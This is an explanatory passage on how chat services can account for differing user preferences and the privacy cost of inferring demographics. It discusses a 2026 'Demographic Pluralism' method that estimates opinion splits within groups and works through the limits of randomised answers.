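People may reveal more about themselves in conversation than they intend. In the invented career conversations, the user's first message contained 71 per cent of the demographic keywords. A service that keeps chat histories may learn a user's age and occupation without asking.

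Asking users directly for the information a task requires is often less intrusive than any of these. A model can ask whether someone wants short or long answers, and the reply reveals little else about them. This does not work when people don't know what they want, or when a service must decide before it can ask.

### Several views within a group

A service can also plan for disagreement without collecting anything about the individual. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how opinions divide within a country. The method uses public statistics to divide the population into groups, for instance by age, gender and religion. A language model then writes several perspectives for each group, and a model predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. The group's estimate is the average of these predictions, and the country's estimate combines the group estimates.

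The researchers measured error with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the predicted and real percentages match. Using only one perspective per group hid real disagreement within the group. Where they could check groups against survey records, using several perspectives reduced the error from 0.381 to 0.267.

The method has no information about how common each perspective is, so it counts them all equally. If eight people in a group of ten want X and two want Y, and the model writes one perspective in favour of each, the estimate could be an even split. The group sizes raise a similar doubt. Wu and colleagues got better results by weighting every group equally than by weighting groups by their estimated share of the population. Equal weights helped because they corrected for predictions that tended to be worse for the larger groups.

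Even a perfect estimate of the split would not identify the two people who want Y. If a chatbot randomly chose X 80 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent of the time, it would match users' wishes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it always chose X. The two would get Y in one answer out of five instead of never. The estimate is more useful as a reason for the chatbot to offer both options or ask, because a fifth of the group wants something else.
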